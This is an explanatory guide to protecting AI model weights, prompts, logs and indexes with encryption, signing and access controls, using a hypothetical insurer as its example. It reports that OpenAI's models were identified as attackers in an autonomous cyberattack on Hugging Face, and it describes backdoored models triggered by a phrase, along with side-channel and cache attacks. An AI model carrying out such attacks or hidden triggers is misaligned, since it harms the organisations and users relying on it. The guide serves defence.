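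The insurer can also permanently lose access to its own encrypted model if its only HSM fails and nobody has backed up the master key. It can download published weights again, but it would have to repeat any training of its own. A second HSM with the same master key prevents this. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, from the US research organisation RAND, recommends forbidding any means of recovering a lost key at its highest level of security, since an attacker could use the same means. But an insurer is much more likely to lose a key by accident than to face the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop.

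### Insiders and compromised servers

Encryption stops people who have no permission to use the key. A server that runs the model must have that permission, so an attacker who controls the server can request the data keys just as the server does, or copy the decrypted weights from its memory. An administrator with the right to load the model can do the same. The master key stays safe inside the HSM in both cases, but the weights still get out. (Some processors can guard weights during computation, even from the machine's administrator.)

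The NSA and its partners therefore recommend two-person control over access to weights. One person requests access, a different person approves, and the system issues a credential for that job alone. This works well for rare actions, such as exporting the model or changing which servers may use the master key, but badly for routine loading, because a server that restarts overnight can't wait for two people to be available. The insurer has to let its servers load the model automatically and protect that route in other ways.

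Two-person control is also much stronger when few people have access. Suppose that any two authorised people can approve an export, and that each has an independent 1% chance in a given year of deciding to steal the weights or losing control of their account.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

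The percentages are illustrative, and the assumption of independence fails if one phishing campaign catches several colleagues. Still, a second approver probably helps a developer with 20 authorised people a great deal, and one with 100 only moderately.

Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To get around this disagreement, RAND proposes giving most staff an interface to the model instead of the file. A researcher can send prompts or run an approved experiment and receive the results, but has no command that copies the weights. Most work on a model does not require reading the whole file, so this restricts staff less than it might seem.

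Isolated storage limits how many systems an attacker can use to reach the weights. The NSA and its partners suggest storing the weights in a separate, highly restricted zone of the network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for the most capable models, called a weight enclave. Each enclave sits in a single building, has no connection to outside networks, and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed.

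Any stray copy of the weights undermines these protections, because a thief would target that copy instead of the enclave. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

Model weights are easier to defend because they are very large compared with the text a model produces. A 200 GB model contains 1.6 trillion bits, which take about 27 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit a second. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer takes about 18.5 days, which gives the defender time to notice.

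A thief can transfer the weights faster by compressing them first. For example, storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | 200 GB model | Compressed to 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
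| 1 megabit a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

The insurer could work within the strictest of these limits. A letter of 1,000 tokens takes up roughly 4,000 bytes, so a limit of 1 megabit per second allows about 31 letters per second, far more than 2,000 staff will request.

A developer with a million users online has a harder problem. If each user received one such letter a minute, the service would send out about 533 megabits a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could steal the 200 GB model in 50 minutes. If the developer spread the traffic over 500 machines, each with its own limit, a thief who controlled one machine would need about 17 days. But a thief who controlled all 500 could take a different piece from each and still finish in 50 minutes.

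This may help explain why RAND describes a "heated debate" over such limits. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right for different systems. A research model that only a few hundred employees use can have a tight limit, but a popular commercial model needs a looser one, which relies on somebody spotting unusual traffic.

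Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls that detect unusual bandwidth use and block the suspicious traffic. The company hoped eventually to set bandwidth limits low enough that removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker with deep access to its systems. It also reported that setting the limits had helped by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that it has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

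Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware, so that it holds even if other defences fail or nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. That would be awkward for a developer that trains one model across several sites, which normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The draft leaves open whether such training would remain possible. The cap also depends on the weights being much larger than any data the developer legitimately needs to send out.

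### RAND's five levels and what developers say they meet

RAND grouped protections for weights into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in and other basics |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; keys in a key management system; phishing-resistant sign-in |
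| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

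The levels are based on the judgement of 32 experts, not on measured rates of break-ins. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Above that, their opinions ranged from SL3 being enough against everyone to no system being able to seriously hinder the strongest states. A level is therefore a useful shorthand for a set of precautions, but reaching it does not guarantee the result in the middle column. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one way in.

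In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its measures are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft begins with the slowest work, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though that does not commit either company to follow it.

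In May 2025, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That is close to the group RAND's SL3 covers, but SL3 includes insiders generally, while Anthropic's policy at the time addressed only basic insider risk and left out sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

Anthropic's more recent Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a broader goal, for its models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says the company cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not yet concentrated on the accompanying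 physical security.

In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic evidently thought its existing protection would not be good enough for the next model, since it gave up six weeks in a close race.

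All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company withholds parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking it. The independent review it planned with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concerned unauthorised actions by its models, not the storage of their weights.

### Known thefts of weights

In 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked irretrievably. It cites reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Once others have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them the way it can suspend a leaked API key.

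No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. That is weak evidence of safety, because a theft can go unnoticed when copying leaves the original file in place, and a developer that discovers one may have reasons not to disclose it.

Attackers also have easier ways to use or copy a model's abilities than stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic models without permission, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. They took no weights. Other attackers copy a model's abilities through its API. Three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation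 Attacks* (2026).

A rival may also want the methods behind a model, which are much harder to contain than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of them can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing traffic also doesn't stop someone from sending out an idea that fits in an email.

### Checking that a downloaded model is genuine

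An insurer that wants to run its own model will probably download one from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its infrastructure. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI later identified its own models as the attackers. Even without such an incident, a customer has reason to check what it downloads, because an encrypted connection protects the file only in transit. If someone has already replaced the file on the site, the customer receives the replacement.

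A hash is the simplest check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit produces a completely different string. The insurer computes the hash of its download and compares it with the hash ETSI requires the developer to publish. At 1 GB a second, hashing 200 GB takes a little over three minutes.

The comparison is reliable only if the source of the published hash is. If the hash appears on the same page as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can also replace the hash. The insurer should get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's website, or rely on a digital signature.

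To sign a model, the developer computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key, much as a passkey signs a login challenge. The insurer verifies the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the download site can replace the model and its hash but can't forge the developer's signature.

A model usually consists of many files, including the parts of the weights, a configuration file and the vocabulary that divides text into tokens. An intruder could leave the weights alone and change the configuration. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a model-signing specification that covers the whole collection:

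1. The developer's software hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. The insurer's software verifies the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A changed or missing file makes the check fail. The insurer should also reject any file that is not on the list, since an added file could contain a program.

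The developer can sign the model with its own key, ideally one held in an HSM, or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore verifies the signer's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signing in a public log. This leaves the developer with no permanent signing key to lose. Someone who hijacks the account can still sign a false model, but the signature will appear in the log, and a developer who monitors the log can warn others.

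Whichever method the developer uses, the insurer has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept. A criminal can publish a model under a name one letter away from the real one and sign it with his own key, and software that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept it. The insurer should also specify the version it expects, because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature.

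Someone could change the model file after it is first checked, so the insurer can verify it each time a server loads it, which adds a few minutes to each start. The insurer can also store the file where the server's account can read it but not change it. According to its roadmap, Anthropic has built a prototype for its own systems that checks whether a running service's answers come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal a substitution made after loading.

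### What a signature cannot prove

A signature proves who released a file and that it has not changed since, but it does not show how the model behaves. A developer could unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it. A dishonest developer could train a model to approve any repair estimate that contains a certain phrase, and the signed file would still pass every check at the insurer.

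The insurer therefore needs to test what it downloads. The NSA and its partners recommend inspecting an imported model in a separate, secure environment before running it in the company's normal one, and scanning it for malicious code where suitable scanners exist. If a deployer chooses a poorly documented model, ETSI requires the deployer to record its reasons, assess the risk, add controls to reduce that risk, and share the record with its users.

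Testing can also miss hidden behaviour, because the insurer could run 10,000 sample claims without including the phrase that triggers it. It is safer to assume that some bad behaviour will go undetected, and to deny the model permissions that would let it do serious damage.

### File formats that can run code

Some model files can run malicious code when a computer loads them. Python, the main programming language of AI, has a file format called pickle that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can include any command, so an attacker can add one that installs malware or copies the server's credentials.

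The safetensors format removes this danger. A safetensors file begins with a short header listing the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers, so a program that reads it has nothing to execute. A bug in that program could still cause trouble, but this is a much smaller risk than using a format that runs commands by design.

The insurer should still check the other files in the folder. Some models need their own Python code to run, and the loading software may have an option to run it automatically. To avoid running malicious code, the insurer can refuse that option or have a programmer read the code first. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the insurer can convert it to safetensors. Ordinary conversion tools may have to load the pickle first, which can run any malicious code hidden in it, so the insurer should convert the file on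 an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

### Why encryption alone may not reveal tampering

The NSA and its partners advise readers to "encrypt safetensors to protect their integrity and confidentiality". Encryption keeps the files confidential, but it protects their integrity only if it is authenticated encryption, which detects changes to the encrypted data.

Many systems encrypt a file by generating a stream of random-looking bits from the key and combining it with the file bit by bit. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. An attacker without the key can therefore change a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 by flipping its sign bit, and the server will decrypt the file without reporting an error.

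The problem is worse for published weights. The attacker can download the original, combine it with the insurer's encrypted copy, and recover the stream of bits used to encrypt it. He can then use that stream to encrypt an entirely different model of the same size and replace the insurer's copy with it. The insurer would then run the attacker's model despite having encrypted its own.

Authenticated encryption lets a server detect changes to encrypted model weights. AES-GCM, for example, encrypts the data and computes a short tag from the result and the key. The server recomputes the tag before using the data and rejects the file if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching tag. If a model is stored in several parts, each part's tag should also cover the part number and the model's version. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute a part from an older version,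 along with that part's wrapped key, and every part would still pass its check.

Authenticated encryption doesn't replace a signature. The same data key encrypts and decrypts, so an intruder on any server that can decrypt the model can also make a forged model with a valid tag. A signature avoids this problem because the servers hold only the public key.

### What the insurer has to protect

If the insurer runs published weights unchanged, it can put little effort into keeping them secret and concentrate on preventing alteration. It should verify the developer's signature or hash, let only a separate account replace the model, and require two people to approve each replacement. It also needs a verified earlier version to restore if an update goes wrong. ETSI recommends that deployers be able to restore a known good state.

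Once the insurer fine-tunes the model on its claims, it should protect the adapted weights as well as it protects the claims files. As a Developer under ETSI's standard, the insurer must also train the model in a dedicated environment and keep the private training data only there or in other development environments. Laws may add other duties. The original developer's hashes no longer match the adapted weights, so the insurer should sign its own version and record which published model it started from.

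The size of the insurer's fine-tuned model may no longer protect it, either. Many companies fine-tune by training an adapter, a small file of changes that the server applies to the published model. The adapter might be 1 GB, and it contains everything confidential, since anyone can download the other 200 GB. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could copy out the adapter in about 2 hours and 13 minutes, compared with 18.5 days for the full model. A limit on outgoing traffic that would protect a developer's model would therefore barely slow this theft. The insurer has to rely more on encrypting the adapter, restricting which accounts can read it, and raising an alert when anything other than the model server reads it.

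Training software also typically saves copies of the model at intervals so that training can resume after a crash, and programmers may keep several versions to compare. Each copy may contain the same private data as the finished model. A sensible rule would be to save these copies only in encrypted storage and delete them when the project ends.

When the insurer retires the model, ETSI requires it to involve whoever is responsible for the data and to delete the relevant data and configuration securely. Envelope encryption makes this easier because destroying the master key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on lost backup tapes. Each model should have its own master key, because destroying a shared key would make the other models unreadable too. Destroying the key does not affect unencrypted copies, so the insurer also needs a record of where copies went.

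## Encrypting prompts, documents and logs

When a handler asks the assistant about a claim, the text of the claim crosses several networks and usually leaves copies on several disks. Encryption can protect the text on both the networks and the disks, but some of the programs along the way have to read it unencrypted.

### One prompt from the browser to the model and back

TLS encrypts one connection at a time. When a browser connects to a server, the server sends a certificate in which an organisation the browser trusts confirms which public key belongs to the web address. The server proves that it holds the matching private key. The two machines also use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out, then use that key to encrypt everything they send with a faster method such as AES.

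Suppose the insurer has written its own application on a developer's API, and a handler asks whether a policy covers a customer's knee operation:

1. Her browser encrypts the question and sends it to the insurer's gateway, the server that receives outside connections. The first TLS connection ends there, and the gateway passes the readable question to the application.
2. The application searches the claims files and adds the policy and a medical report to the prompt.
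3. The application opens a second TLS connection, to the developer's API. This one may end at another company's servers, if the developer pays that company to filter its incoming traffic.
4. The developer's servers check the API key, perhaps screen the prompt for abuse, and pass it to the model.
5. The answer returns over the same two connections. The insurer's application decrypts it, may log it, and encrypts it again for the browser.

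| Where the text is | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| The handler's laptop | The handler, her browser extensions and any malware |
| Her Wi-Fi and internet provider | Nobody, though they see addresses, sizes and times |
| Insurer's gateway, application and document search | The insurer's administrators, and its host if it rents the machines |
| The network between insurer and developer | Nobody, with the same exception |
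| Developer's outer servers | The developer, and any company that filters its traffic |
| The model's server | The developer and its host, unless the processor encrypts its memory |

People sometimes call this arrangement end-to-end encryption. In a messaging app, that term means only the two people talking can read the messages, but here one "end" is another company's server. The padlock in the handler's browser shows only that the first connection is encrypted.

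Many companies also let an inspection proxy read staff traffic. The proxy decrypts the traffic to look for malware and encrypts it again, which works because the company has set its laptops to trust the proxy's certificates. If the insurer subscribes to a finished product, the proxy may be the only place where the insurer can see what staff send. The proxy's logs then need as much protection as the claims files.

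A common mistake with the second connection is to switch off the certificate check to get past an error during testing, then forget to switch it back on. The application still encrypts its traffic, but it will send the prompt and the API key to anyone on the network path who poses as the developer.

### Mutual TLS between internal services

Inside the insurer's network, the gateway, the application and the document search often exchange readable text, because people assume that the network is safe. An intruder on any machine there may be able to read the traffic or query the search index directly. Ordinary TLS would stop the eavesdropping, but it proves only the server's identity, so the index would still answer any program that connected. Mutual TLS makes the caller prove its identity too:

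1. The insurer runs a private certificate authority, which issues a certificate to each service.
2. When the application connects to the index, the index presents its certificate and asks for the application's.
3. The application sends its certificate and signs a digest of the exchange so far with its private key. A certificate is public, so an intruder who has copied one but lacks the key can't produce the signature.
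4. The index checks the signature, checks that the insurer's authority issued the certificate, and looks for the application's name on its list of permitted callers.

The last check is easy to forget. Without it, the index accepts any service that has a certificate, so the program that publishes the canteen menu can request medical reports.

A service also stops working when its certificate expires. An insurer with 40 services and certificates that last a day would need 14,600 renewals a year, so software such as SPIRE has to renew them automatically. Mutual TLS identifies only the application, so the index still needs the handler's identity to apply her permissions.

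### What the size of a packet gives away

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services stream the tokens to the reader as they appear. Encryption hides the letters of each token but not its length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that the methods TLS normally uses produce an encrypted message as long as the original plus a constant.

In this example, an answer begins "The knee is", and the fixed part of every packet is 100 bytes. Each character takes one byte, and the second and third tokens include the space before the word.

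| Token | Characters | Packet size | With random padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 3 | 103 bytes | 120 bytes |
| " knee" | 5 | 105 bytes | 109 bytes |
| " is" | 3 | 103 bytes | 132 bytes |

An observer who has used the service knows the constant and can subtract it to get the token lengths, which are 3, 5 and 3 characters. Thousands of phrases fit those three lengths, but far fewer sensible answers fit a sequence of two hundred. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model trained to do so could turn such sequences back into plausible sentences. If the service sent all three tokens in one packet of 111 bytes, the observer would learn only their total length, 11 characters.

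McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to identify the topic of a conversation instead of its words. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to 28 models 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets. Then they trained three kinds of classifier: LightGBM (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), and a version of the small language model BERT that processed the sizes and times as if they were words. They tested the classifiers on phrasings they had left out of training.

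Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier gets 100% and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Size usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, an LSTM scored 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from times alone. The best scores for Google's and Amazon's models were lower, between 71% and 84%.

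A spy watching a whole network would find few conversations about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mix of 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on that topic. For 17 models, the classifier could identify a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those models it could identify half.

The 100% precision is uncertain because 11,716 ordinary questions are too few to rule out a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 ordinary conversations. At that rate, a classifier that catches a fifth of the targets would have a precision of only 17%. McDonald and Bar Or call the figures projections and advise reading them conservatively. They also expect a real attacker to do better with more data, and with conversations longer than the single questions they tested.

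The handler who works from home is the most exposed of the insurer's staff, because her internet provider can link the traffic to her household. Between the insurer's servers and the developer, an observer sees many handlers' answers together and would struggle to tell whose is whose. The study did not test whether an observer could tell one insurance topic from another, such as a fraud investigation from a routine repair. That may well be harder than picking out money laundering from questions about rainbows and job interviews.

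### Padding, batching and what they cost

*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the study, reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections by November 2025. OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" to its streamed answers and filled it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral added a similar field.

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it resisted them unusually well.

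| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft no longer considers the padded service a practical risk. The score fell by less than five points, but small differences in this score matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, for one model with a score of 93.4%, an observer had 100% precision when catching a twentieth of the target conversations but only 2.3% when catching a tenth. Padding therefore makes surveillance much less productive without ending it. It also leaves the timing unchanged.

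Users would barely notice batching. At 50 tokens a second, for example, a batch of five arrives every tenth of a second. Batches of that size removed most of the risk for most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, but Alibaba's models already averaged 4.4 tokens a packet and their traffic still revealed the topic. Sending the whole answer at once hides everything except its total length and the time it took, but the handler would wait 20 seconds to see any of a 1,000-token letter. For work that nobody watches, such as summarising claims overnight, the insurer can turn streaming off.

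In the API option, the developer's padding protects only the developer's connection. The insurer's application unpacks the answer and streams it to the browser over the first connection, so the insurer's programmers have to add padding or batching there.

Some attacks recover more than a topic. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several, including one that could extract the contents of a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens a second. The paper on that attack also proposes padding packets and grouping tokens as defenses.

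### Prompt caches shared between customers

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can start its answer. Many services store the results of that processing and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. Zheng and colleagues, whose work McDonald and Bar Or summarise, showed that an attacker using the same server can exploit this difference in speed to learn what other people have sent.

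The attacker guesses how someone else's prompt begins and sends the guess. If answers normally start after 0.8 seconds and this one starts after 0.2, the guess was probably right, and he can extend it by a few words and try again. TLS doesn't stop him, because he doesn't need to intercept any traffic.

The insurer has some protection from outsiders, who would first have to guess the system prompt that begins all its prompts. A colleague using the same application already has that part right. The risk is greater with a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. An attacker then needs only a rough guess and may receive another user's answer.

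The remedy is a separate cache for each customer and, within the insurer, for each group of staff with the same permissions. This is slightly less efficient because the developer has to process shared text separately for each customer. Only the developer can make this change, so the insurer should ask it whether other customers' prompts can share the insurer's cache.

### Chat logs and the search index

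The NSA and its partners advise organisations to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to encrypt the logs at rest. If each of the insurer's 2,000 staff asked 20 questions a day, the logs would gain 10 million exchanges over a year of 250 working days, many with medical details.

The insurer can reduce the danger by splitting the log into two parts. One records who asked, when, which files the assistant opened and what it did, and the insurer might keep that for years. The other holds the full text, encrypted under a different key and kept for a shorter time. That time can't be too short, though. If an invoice contained a hidden instruction, the full text may be the only evidence of what the model read, and the insurer may not suspect anything until the customer complains months later.

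Disk encryption alone leaves the logs readable to a database administrator. If the application encrypts the text of each exchange before storing it in the database, the administrator sees only scrambled text, but nobody can search the logs for a word without decrypting them first.

The search index needs similar care, even where it looks like a file of meaningless numbers. It stores each passage as a list of numbers called an embedding. A list of 1,000 numbers at 4 bytes each takes up 4,000 bytes, while a 200-word passage takes up about 1,200, so the list has room for most of what the passage contains. A thief can recover much of the passage by guessing its text, converting the guess with the same embedding model, measuring how far the result is from the stolen numbers, and changing words to bring it closer. He can get a better first guess by training a model on text that he has converted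 himself. Short passages are easier to recover than long ones, and he can always test a specific suspicion, such as whether a named customer has diabetes.

Vector databases index passages as lists of numbers, and many also store the original text beside them, so a thief doesn't have to reconstruct the text from the numbers. An insurer that indexes its claims files should therefore encrypt the index as carefully as the files themselves. Even then, an intruder who controls the running database can copy the numbers, because the database must have them in readable form to compare them.

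### Backups and deletion

The agencies recommend backups that nobody can change, especially for logs. They also recommend deleting data so that it can't be recovered. These recommendations conflict when a customer's data must be deleted from a backup that can't be changed.

The insurer can resolve most of the conflict by encrypting each claim with its own data key and destroying that key when the claim's retention period ends. As with a retired model, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, and the backup doesn't have to be altered. Keys of 32 bytes for 500,000 claims take up only 16 MB. The insurer has to keep those keys out of the unchangeable backup, because it couldn't destroy them there.

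Deleting a claim means deleting the original file, its passages and embeddings in the index, any cached answers, the chat logs and the suppliers' copies. If the insurer rebuilt its index weekly and kept ordinary backups for 90 days, a passage could survive for 97 days after someone deleted the file. Restoring an old backup would also bring back deleted claims, so the insurer needs to keep a list of their claim numbers, with no other details, and delete those claims again after every restoration.

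### What a supplier can read under each arrangement

A supplier that stores prompts, whether a vendor or a developer, may offer up to three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can still read | What the insurer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier holds the keys | Live prompts and everything stored | Protection if someone steals the supplier's disks or backups |
| Customer-managed keys | Live prompts, and stored text while the key is active | The power to cut off access, and a record of each use of the key |
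| Zero retention | Live prompts, then only account details, times and token counts | No stored text for a thief to take later, apart from any exceptions |

With customer-managed keys, the insurer controls a master key in a key service, and the supplier's software has to call that service to unwrap the data keys. If the insurer disables the master key, stored conversations become unreadable, usually after a short delay because the software keeps unwrapped keys for a while. Disabling the key doesn't retrieve anything the supplier has already copied elsewhere. As with encrypted weights, losing the master key would leave the insurer unable to read its own records.

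Despite the name, the supplier can still read the data whenever the assistant is working.

Zero retention gives better protection against a later break-in at the supplier, but the insurer usually has to trust that the supplier deletes the text. Features that depend on storage, such as conversation history and uploaded files, either stop working or aren't covered by the promise. Zero retention can also make a break-in harder to investigate. If a thief uses the insurer's API key from his own computer, his prompts never pass through the insurer's application, and a supplier that keeps no text can't tell the insurer what he sent.

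Abuse monitoring is the exception most likely to matter. A developer can run automatic filters on live prompts under any of these arrangements. It may also keep a separate copy of suspicious exchanges, encrypted with its own keys, for its staff to review, even if the customer has zero retention. Claims files often describe arson, assault and overdoses, so a filter may flag the medical report that the insurer most wants to keep private. The contract should state what the developer keeps after a filter flags an exchange, how long it keeps it, and who reads it.

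For medical claims sent through an API, zero retention combined with the insurer's own encrypted logs seems the best choice. Customer-managed keys suit a finished product that has to store conversations to work.

### Quantum-resistant encryption for records that stay sensitive

The public-key methods traditionally used in TLS to agree on a secret key rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could solve them. None powerful enough exists yet, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

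A medical report that crosses the internet in January 2027 might have to stay private for 30 years. If someone recorded that traffic, and a quantum computer that could break the encryption were built in 2040, the report would be exposed for the last 17 of those years. No later upgrade could protect the recording. AES is much less vulnerable to quantum computers, so stored files encrypted with it are safer than recorded traffic, provided that the insurer hasn't encrypted the AES keys with an older public-key method.

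AI is a second reason to hurry. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details and said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about discoveries by AI companies, and the NSA published advice on moving faster.

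Two of those standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the mathematics of structured lattices. In separate work, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on related lattice problems, which has caused some confusion. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that using the attack against even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The group expects improvements but still recommends migrating, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older methods.

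CIRG also encourages hybrid key exchange, in which the browser and server agree on one secret by an older method and another by ML-KEM, then combine the two into the key they use. An attacker has to break both methods to get the key. The group recommends ML-KEM's highest security level where an application can support it. At that level, the hybrid adds about 3 KB to the start of each connection, less than a small image on a web page.

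The current deadlines bind governments and companies that have set their own. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for US agencies and Google.

| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems, the critical ones earlier |
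| 2029 | Google | Complete its own move |
| 2030, previously 2035 | US federal agencies | Complete the mandatory move |

The insurer can't upgrade a connection alone, because both ends have to support the new method. It can update the gateway that its handlers' browsers connect to, but it depends on the developer to update the API. The head of the UK's NCSC advises organisations to find out their cloud provider's plans and to adopt the centre's recommended TLS settings, while telling most users to take a measured approach.

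The connections that carry medical reports outside the insurer should come first. Signatures can usually wait longer than key exchange, since a forged signature in 2040 can't reveal a conversation from 2027. But they shouldn't wait indefinitely, because only a small group of people knows which methods the AI discoveries affect.

### Retiring 1024-bit RSA keys

RSA, one of the older public-key methods, uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can reconstruct the private key. On 19 September 2026, Weis published the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found with Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026), so it used roughly 1,100 graphics processors at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on those processors.

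The usual formula for the best published method suggests that a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years. That would take about a month on 10,000 processors and cost some $16 million at an illustrative $2 an hour for each, which a government or a large technology company could afford. The price has probably fallen since. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys in November. Keys of 2048 bits remain secure against these attacks, and the same formula suggests that breaking one would take about a trillion GPU-years.

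Public websites stopped using 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago, and *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) gives 2048 bits as today's minimum. The insurer is more likely to find old keys inside its own network, where its private certificate authority isn't bound by that minimum. Document scanners, remote-access equipment and links to long-standing partners are good places to look.

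Someone who factored such a key could impersonate the server and might also be able to read its past traffic. In older versions of TLS, a browser could encrypt the session's secret with the server's RSA key, so anyone who factored that key could decrypt every recorded session that used this method. TLS 1.3 removed that option and normally creates new key material for each connection. If a scanner supports neither TLS 1.3 nor a longer key, the insurer can connect it by cable to a small proxy that supports both, and replace the scanner when the budget allows.

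## Protecting data while the model is processing it

A model produces each token by multiplying and adding billions of numbers. Ordinary encryption turns those numbers into random-looking bits, and multiplying those bits gives nonsense. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights and the prompt first, and anyone who administers the machine can then read both in its memory.

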